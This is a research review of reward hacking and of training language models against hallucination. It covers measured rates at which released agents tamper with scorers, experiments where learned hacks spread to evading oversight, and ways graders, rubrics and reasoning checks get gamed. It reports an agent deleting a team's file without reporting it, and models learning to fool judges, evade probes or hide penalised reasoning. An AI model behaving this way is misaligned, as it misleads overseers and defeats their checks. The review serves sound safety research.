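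### How often do released models cheat on tasks?

Most current figures on reward hacking come from agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When agents cheat, they usually pass a test without doing the work. The research group METR found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, hacked the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). METR may have missed some cases.

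On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have alerted the model to that option. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. Because rates can differ this much between sets of tasks, a model's "reward-hacking rate" means little without a description of the test.

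If visibility is the reason, it complicates the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to print the scoring rule next to each question, because a model that knows exactly how a program recognises an error could use that knowledge to avoid detection. But the proposal only requires telling the model the penalty for an error, which helps it decide when to abstain. Developers could therefore publish the penalty and keep the grader's code and instructions hidden.

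*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) later tested more models for specification gaming, another common name for reward hacking, in coding and other tasks. Every frontier model in the study exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. Similarly, *AbstentionBench* found that models with extra reasoning training abstained less when they should have. In both cases, models trained to reach a rewarded result became less careful about how they got there, but the two results may not share a cause.

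In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. A model could skip a verification step, infer the answer from data stored alongside the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluated it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found that the models' written reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes. Developers could therefore catch many of these hacks by reading that reasoning. They can't rely on it to catch a model that leaves a doubtful fact out of a biography, because the model can do that without planning to deceive the grader.

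The most recent rates come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test checks whether agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

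| Models | Share of scenarios gamed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models could easily change in a repeat. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by this imprecision. Rates also vary widely between models from the same company, as the two Google rows show. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

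The scenarios test what an agent does to files, scorers and permissions. They don't measure hallucination, so a model could leave every scorer alone and still invent a composer's date of birth. A good result on one of the tracker's tests also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon had the best results against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model processes. The Gemini 4 models were well behind the leaders on reward hacking.

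The figures also describe released models, so they can't show how often a model exploited its grader during training. Developers may have found the hacks and trained them away before release.

### Does learning one hack lead to others?

If a model learns to game only one grader, developers can correct it by fixing that grader. A general habit of looking for loopholes would be more worrying. Researchers can test whether models develop such a habit by deliberately teaching them to hack.

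*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on low-stakes examples of hacking, then tested them on tasks where a hack would cause serious harm. Successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, the training examples included no oversight, but the test required the model to take action to evade it. The rate rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini.

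All the tasks were synthetic, and people who checked the scenarios found that 88% of those with a possible hack worked as intended. The test tasks differed in content from the training tasks but had a similar structure, so the models may have learned to recognise a familiar kind of puzzle rather than to cheat in general. They also learned by imitating examples, whereas a model trained with a hallucination penalty finds its hacks by trial and error.

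Hacks that a model finds through reinforcement learning can also have wider effects. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on synthetic documents and then trained on coding tasks from a production environment. Once it was hacking successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misaligned behaviour increased on all six evaluations of other conduct. The training was realistic, but the result doesn't measure the risk for an ordinary model because this one was fine-tuned on the documents first.

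Both experiments are only analogous to training with hallucination penalties, because their models had learned to cheat on tasks, not to omit facts or refuse questions. Shortening a biography involves no trick that a model could reuse on a coding test, and it may teach the model only to write less. The analogy is closer for a model that has learned to deceive its grader, as OpenAI's model did when it printed false word counts after its sentences.

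Experiments with hallucination penalties provide evidence of a narrower kind of spread, from one set of questions to another. In Che and colleagues' experiment, refusals learned on hard questions spread to easy ones, but Wang and colleagues' model refused only when the prompt mentioned refusing. How far a habit spreads therefore depends partly on what the model has learned to associate with the reward.

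## Do stronger graders, or several together, prevent gaming?

Switching to a stronger grader or combining the verdicts of several usually reduces gaming but doesn't prevent it. Graders often make the same mistakes, and even a perfect grader checks only the criteria in its instructions.

### What each way of combining verdicts rewards

Suppose five graders score two answers. All five give the honest answer 1.5 points. The other answer contains a trick that fools one grader into giving it 6 points, while the other four give it 1 point each.

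| Rule | Honest answer | Trick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.5 | 0.0 |

With the mean, a model can succeed by getting one grader to overrate its answer by a wide margin. The other rules prevent this, but the minimum and the variance rule score good answers too low when a single grader is too strict. If four graders give a good answer 4 points and the fifth wrongly gives it −1, the mean is still 3, but the minimum is −1 and the variance rule gives 1. A model trained under either of these two rules learns to avoid any claim that a single grader might mark down, which can include true but obscure facts.

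The strictest rule for combining graders' yes-or-no verdicts on a claim is unanimity, which passes the claim only if every grader accepts it. The table assumes three graders that each pass 10% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones.

| Rule | False claims passed | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 5% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity of three, independent errors | 0.1% | 14% |
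| Either rule, identical errors | 10% | 5% |

Rejecting 14% of true claims makes omission more attractive. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 4. With one grader, a claim is worth including if its chance of being true is above 82%. If all the graders must accept it, that threshold rises to 93%. If a rejected claim loses 9 points, even a claim that is certainly true loses 0.43 points on average under unanimity, so the model scores best by claiming nothing. With a majority vote, the thresholds for the two penalties are about 80% and 90%, the same as with an error-free grader.

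All-or-nothing rewards magnify the effect. With one grader, a biography of twenty true claims passes 36% of the time and one of five true claims passes 77% of the time. When every grader must approve, the rates fall to 5% and 46%, so the short biography becomes ten times as likely to pass as the long one, up from twice as likely.

### Early experiments with several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues adapted the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They replaced the single small reward model with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

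They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the minimum or the variance rule, the gold score never fell as the number of answers grew, but with the mean it fell when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's, or about 75% higher with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

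Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They then compared ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, when a separately pretrained ensemble picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

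Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a summariser for factuality, using reward models that judged whether the source supported the summary. Ensembles helped little. Summaries rapidly became shorter and included fewer numbers with every individual reward model and with the ensemble. The researchers suggest that all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy of writing short answers. This is their most relevant result for hallucination penalties, because an ensemble can't correct a preference for omission that all its members share.

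Other habits spread in the same way. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, about half the answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of answers in the preference data. A variance rule would not have penalized this, because it lowers the reward only when graders disagree. Training can move a model towards answers unlike any in the graders' training data, and all the graders may misjudge those answers in the same way.

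Separate reward models also take more memory and computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less of both, such as several small scoring layers on one shared network, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. Since separate pretraining made ensembles more robust, sharing most of a network probably loses some of that robustness.

### How independent are graders from different companies?

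Many graders are now general language models rather than specially trained reward models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Nine models from seven families each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking a claim against a document. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer.

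A standard formula converts the average correlation between the graders' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent graders:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

By this formula, nine graders (k = 9) with the measured correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of equally correlated graders could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. When all nine graders agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

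Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators disagreed, so graders may be more independent on claims that a document clearly settles. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds shared errors in another panel too. Its ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, the prompt or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

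Correlation of this size makes requiring unanimous approval considerably less effective. Two graders that each pass 10% of false claims would both pass 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 4.5% if their errors on false claims had a correlation of 0.39. Training can raise that share further, because it makes the model produce more of whatever every grader accepts.

### Several graders inside the training run

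In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using pairs of language models as graders and a rubric for each question. In one method, they weighted the grader's rating by its confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the ratings 1 to 5. In another, they dropped answers on which the two graders strongly disagreed. The table gives scores out of 100 on HealthBench, the test of health answers used for *Baichuan-M3*.

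| Grader during training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 36.4 |

Averaging the two graders did worse than using the better one alone. Most of the gain came from dropping disputed answers, which were about 5% of the total for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. To drop an answer, the researchers gave it the average reward of its group, so its advantage was zero and the update ignored it. The minimum rule counts a dispute against the answer, so dropping should put less pressure on a model to avoid facts that graders find hard to confirm. But Liu and colleagues note that dropping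 can discard an answer in which one grader has correctly spotted a dangerous error.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a test on 1,000 of the questions, the score was 31.4 with no answers dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. This erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs affect the score. On a science test, where the researchers trained five models per setting, the advantage over the best single grader was not statistically significant. HealthBench scores measure the overall quality of answers, not how often the models hallucinated.

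### What a stronger grader changes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the grader's quality matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the grader marked as met. In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the strong one 4.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%.

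To detect gaming, the researchers used a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so they missed any wrong credit that even one member accepted.

Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions produced a similar rise. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

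HealthBench scores confirmed that the weak grader's rising scores were misleading. The model scored 21.4 on HealthBench before training. Training with the weak grader raised this to 29.3 at step 200, but it fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader ended at 31.6.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both failed in much the same ways. In 36% of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35%, the grader credited a point the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but imprecise statement. Because the two graders share these weaknesses, combining them may help less than their separate error rates suggest.

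Some of the strong grader's apparent errors may be mistakes by the panel, because the two matched medical experts' judgements about equally well. The panel's consensus scored 80.5 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, while the strong grader scored 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3.

The researchers also found a sign of gaming that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. It was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's score was still rising. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

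Training with a stronger grader can also hide gaming from the people evaluating the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes models trained with graders that reason before giving a verdict. These models learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

### Why a better grader can't repair an incomplete rubric

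The model trained on medical questions with the strong grader is the clearest example of this problem. The panel of three judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
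| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding unwanted content carried 8.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every false statement it might make, so even a grader that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward the longer answer.

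Adding the criterion "contains no incorrect statements" to a rubric deters only the first false claim in an answer. If the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and an answer already fails this one, a new paragraph that meets one more criterion adds 0.1 to the reward, however many false claims it contains. Before training, the model's answers met only 36% of the criteria about correctness, so in many of them another false claim would not have lowered the reward. A penalty that grows with each false claim would avoid this, though it would bring back the incentive to omit information.

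The factual correctness score can fall without each claim becoming less reliable, because the judges' scale counted mistakes. It gave 5 points for one or two mistakes and 1 point for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate scores lower. The researchers found almost no correlation between meeting the inclusion criteria and the error rate. The judges were also told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which probably contributed to their preference for the original model.

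Even so, the stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The researchers trained only one model per setting and didn't test a more balanced rubric, so the explanation based on the rubric's weights fits the evidence but isn't proven.

### A separate check for evasive answers

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, judges answers on a criterion besides accuracy. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. An answer counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge the answers, and the test averages their scores because models tend to favour their own outputs.

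The judges then decide separately whether the answer adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this sentence, so it would pass the accuracy check, but it fails the second check because it gives no reasons.

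If this combination were used as a training reward, empty answers would earn nothing. It would be less effective against partial omission, because an answer that gives three of a document's six reasons might still count as adequate. The second check is also a yes-or-no verdict, so a model would gain nothing by adding detail once its answer was good enough to pass.

The judges' error rates also show why averaging was sensible. On 402 hand-labelled examples, the three judges passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that contained unsupported claims, and rejected between 5% and 17% of the accurate ones. If their errors were independent, requiring all three to pass an answer would let through only about 8% of the answers with unsupported claims, but would reject 30% of the accurate ones. These rates apply to the original judges. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), version 2 of the test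 keeps the same prompts but uses updated judge models, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Rewards read from inside the model

A grader can use a model's internal activations, not just its text, to judge the model's claims. The research company Goodfire took this approach in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

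During training, one probe finds the claims in an answer and another flags those that are probably false. In a separate step, the model must maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem, and the reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Computing rewards this way cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

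The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. The researchers divide the total into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less in its first drafts.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in the text that followed.
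- 13 points came from the corrections themselves, each chosen by the probes from 32 attempts.

The smaller gain in first drafts is the fairest comparison with an ordinary hallucination penalty. The model achieved it while making almost as many claims as before training, an average of 63.4 per answer against 63.6. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1 claims.

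A model trained against a probe could learn to change its activations so that false claims look true. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. The trained model could then influence the reward only through what it wrote. After 360 training steps, they tested the probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes picked successful corrections and retractions about as often as they did on the frozen copy. The researchers caution that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

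In tests, the probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model successfully corrected or retracted 58% of those, or about a third of the total. Because the probes learned from Gemini's verdicts and Gemini also graded the final results, any mistake that Gemini consistently makes could affect both the reward and the measured improvement.

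## Does grading each sentence or reasoning step help?

Grading sentences or reasoning steps separately, known as process-level feedback, can help a model learn which of its statements to change. In the most direct test, it raised accuracy by about two percentage points compared with averaging the same grades into one score. But it doesn't remove the incentive to pad answers, and grading a model's reasoning creates problems that grading its answer does not.

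### What a single score can't show

Ordinary GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage. Suppose a biography has 20 sentences, each with an 85% chance of being true, and the reward is the share of true sentences. If one particular sentence is false, the biography still scores above average about 20% of the time because enough of the other sentences are true. The update then makes the false sentence more probable. A true sentence appears in a below-average biography about 32% of the time and becomes less probable. These mistakes average out over many samples, but they slow learning.

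Grading each sentence of a long answer locates the errors in the text that the user reads. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader can check those steps too. A grader that checks only the final answer can reward a right answer reached through false steps.

Small models often give a supported answer after unsupported reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B questions about news articles. The article supported 67% of the model's answers, but it supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of cases, or 39% when the researchers counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer. For cases with a right answer and unsupported reasoning, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions.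 That figure overstates the usual risk, because the researchers kept only the hardest of five questions in each case.

### Why facts are harder to check than algebra

Process-level feedback became prominent through work on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used human labels for the individual steps of a model's solutions. The same year, Wu and colleagues used fine-grained human feedback to train reward models that score segments of an answer.

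A program can often check whether a line of algebra follows from the lines before it, but a grader needs an outside source to check a date of birth, and that source may not mention the date. The result also depends on which source the grader uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results had supported.

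Grading each sentence also requires many fact checks. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 training updates with three questions each, 16 responses per question and five sentences per response, which require 24,000 checks. In June 2026, *BALTO* still described rewards for individual words or word fragments as underexplored in hallucination research.

### Rewarding sentences that the evidence supports

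Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, developed a method called FSPO for questions that come with Wikipedia passages. The method splits the model's reasoning into sentences, and a checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares each one with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with remarks such as "Wait". The reward for the whole response is

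reward = answer score + average sentence score

where the answer score is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

GRPO converts this reward into an advantage, A, and FSPO then adjusts its sign. Words in supported sentences get +|A|, words in contradicted sentences get −|A|, and all other words keep A. If a response has an advantage of −0.8 because its final answer is wrong, words in its supported sentences get +0.8, so the update still encourages them. Words in contradicted and neutral sentences get −0.8.

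FSPO can give sentences odd weights because the size of the adjustment depends on the whole response. A supported sentence in a very bad response, with an advantage of −2, is reinforced four times as strongly as the same sentence in a response with an advantage of 0.5. Li and Ng claim that a supported or contradicted sentence always gives the model something to learn from, but by their formula FSPO corrects nothing when all the responses in a group earn the same reward.

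They trained three models on 2,000 such questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO for the mathematics. The table shows scores before and after training. TruthfulQA measures how often answers are truthful, HaluEval-QA tests whether the model can pick the correct answer from two, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
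|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Guessing would score 50 on HaluEval-QA, but all three untrained models scored lower, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a valid response. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO also improves many of these scores, which makes GRPO a more informative baseline than the untrained models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, FSPO beat GRPO both with the answer score alone and with the averaged sentence score added. FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so shorter responses don't explain its advantage.

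The benefit was less consistent when Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran FSPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. FSPO scored higher than GRPO on HaluEval-QA (73.4 against 69.8) but lower on TruthfulQA (49.1 against 54.5). FSPO was a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it.

### Does it matter where the reward goes?

Fan and colleagues tested this directly with CorVer, a grader that uses less compute. A small model finds the subject and object of each sentence, and a program counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. The sentence gets −0.2 for no occurrences, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with no occurrences were correct, compared with 81% of those with 20 or more.

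They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with this signal, along with rewards for a right answer and a valid format. One version applied each sentence's score to the words in that sentence, while the other applied the average score to the whole response.

| Reward | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.3% |
| Answer and format | 32.6% |
| Answer, format and averaged sentence scores | 35.5% |
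| Answer, format and separate sentence scores | 37.7% |

Separate scores did better on all five tests. This is good evidence that assigning the reward to the right sentence helps, although the tests used one model and measured short answers. The reasoning improved less than the answers. On a set of questions that require combining facts, the share of supported claims in the reasoning rose from 83.7% before training to 85.0% with CorVer.

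CorVer also trained faster, averaging 1 hour 49 minutes on two Qwen models, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO. But the program ignores what a sentence says about its subject and object, so "Einstein was born in Ulm" and "Einstein never visited Ulm" could get the same score. It also penalises correct but obscure facts. A model can therefore earn reward by mentioning well-known associations. Fan and colleagues found that after training, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes got questions wrong because it had turned to familiar background knowledge instead of the fact the question asked for.

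### Padding with true steps

Averaged sentence scores have the same weakness as factual precision, because a model can raise them by adding easy true sentences without correcting its errors. If a true sentence scores 1 and a false one 0, a five-sentence response with one false sentence scores 0.80. Adding 15 easy true sentences raises this to 0.95. Under Li and Ng's rule, which gives a contradicted sentence −1, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.90. FSPO's sign change still discourages the false sentence, but it also encourages the 15 easy ones.

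Nie and colleagues saw this kind of padding even without averaging. Their method, FaithRL, scores each reasoning sentence 1 if the source supports it and −1 if it doesn't. The model learned to write steps that were correct but added no information. To discourage this, the researchers used a program to detect supported sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. The first sentence to resemble an earlier one loses 0.2 points, the next to resemble the same one loses 0.4, and so on until no credit is left. This catches restatements, but an irrelevant sentence still gets full credit if the source supports it and it doesn't resemble an earlier one.

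When a sentence fails the check, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. GRPO can then compare two responses with the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows the cut.

The table gives averages over five reading tests for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The answer score measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference.

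| Training | Answers supported by the source | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the deduction for restatements | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| FaithRL without second attempts | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Without second attempts, FaithRL hardly increased the share of supported answers, so most of that gain depended on comparing two continuations, not on the sentence scores alone. The deduction for restatements made little difference. In a separate test on news articles, FaithRL reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers from 21% to 8%.

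*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages long lists of doubtful claims by subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim, whether or not it is correct. With a penalty of 0.3, including a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 30% chance of being right. A claim that is easy to get right still adds almost 0.7 points on average, however little it helps the reader.

### Should a wrong answer earn credit for true steps?

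Li and Ng reward supported sentences whether or not the final answer is right. This gives the model some feedback on questions it always gets wrong, but it also lets the model earn reward for true statements that don't lead to an answer. FaithRL rewards supported steps only when the answer is right, and penalises all the reasoning, including true steps, when the answer is wrong. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) also withholds the reasoning reward when the answer is wrong, to prevent reward hacking.

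*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite choice. In its original version, a right answer earns 2 points, whatever the reasoning contains. A wrong answer loses 1 point but earns back one fifteenth of a point for each supported fact in the reasoning, up to 1 point. A valid format adds 1 point and an invalid one subtracts 1.

Ren and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes alone can reinforce "lucky" chains of hallucination, but their reward has this problem too, because it doesn't penalize false reasoning when the answer is right. Even when the answer is wrong, the reward counts supported facts without subtracting false ones. If all the responses to a hard question are wrong and correctly formatted, their advantages depend only on how many supported facts each contains, up to the limit of 15.

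Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their models on 1,798 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows what each part of the reward then added for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then format reward | 36.8 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then format and answer rewards | 37.8 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then all three rewards | 38.2 | 4.6 |

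Most of the improvement thus came from the fine-tuning. The fact reward added about half a point on each test.

The SimpleQA score also leaves out questions that the model declines, so a model can raise it by abstaining more often. Amatya and colleagues found that the released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions. They describe a later version of the reward that gives 1 point for declining. Their own training runs collapsed into refusal when they skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the released learning rate. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with KnowRL for longer, it refused more often without becoming more accurate.

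### Checking steps against other responses

Hu and colleagues compare a model's responses with one another, so they don't need an outside source. They analysed Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to 2,500 problems. In about two thirds of the wrong answers, the model had made a factual error in its reasoning but gave the correct fact when asked about it separately. Some of these corrections may be luck, because a separate question gives the model another try. If a model usually knows a fact, most of its other responses should state it correctly.

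SSC-GRPO has the model judge whether each of its other responses to the same question supports or contradicts a given step. Responses with a right final answer count four times as much as those with a wrong one. The method then changes the step's advantage, typically by about 5% and never by more than 20%. This is a much smaller change than FSPO's, which reverses the advantage's sign. Training collapsed when the researchers removed the limits.

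On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SSC-GRPO averaged 66.0 across seven tests of mathematics and hallucination, compared with 64.3 for GRPO, but training took 43% longer. The method can correct occasional errors, but it can't correct an error that the model makes in every response, and may even reinforce it, because the false step matches those in the other responses.

### Grading the reasoning itself

Wang and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing reward shortened long answers, compared three ways for the grader to treat the model's reasoning: checking every claim in it, checking a summary the model wrote afterwards, or ignoring it. Checking the full reasoning was expensive, and it improved results on questions about documents but worsened them on LongFact.

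Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader counted tentative steps as false claims. A model might write, "Perhaps she was born in 1847. No, 1852 fits better." A grader that checks each claim separately would mark the first sentence as false, even though the second corrects it. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model then gets no reward because of one discarded guess. This discourages it from considering alternatives, or at least from writing them down.

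Grading summaries was meant as a compromise, but the final results don't clearly favour it. Across six comparisons (two models on three tests of long answers), grading only the answer produced more fully correct answers in four, while grading the summary produced a higher share of correct claims in four. On TriviaQA, grading the summary gave Qwen3-4B more right answers (45% against 41%) but also more wrong ones (29% against 19%). A summary also lets the model leave its false steps out of what the grader reads.

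Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that rewarding a model's reasoning for how it looks can make it a less reliable record, because the model can learn to hide what the grader would penalise. Developers would then lose a way to detect gaming. Grading only the answer's sentences avoids this problem. Fan and colleagues rewarded sentences in both the reasoning and the answer, so it is unclear how much of their improvement would remain if only the answer were rewarded.

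## How is evasion told apart from honest uncertainty, and what do released models show?

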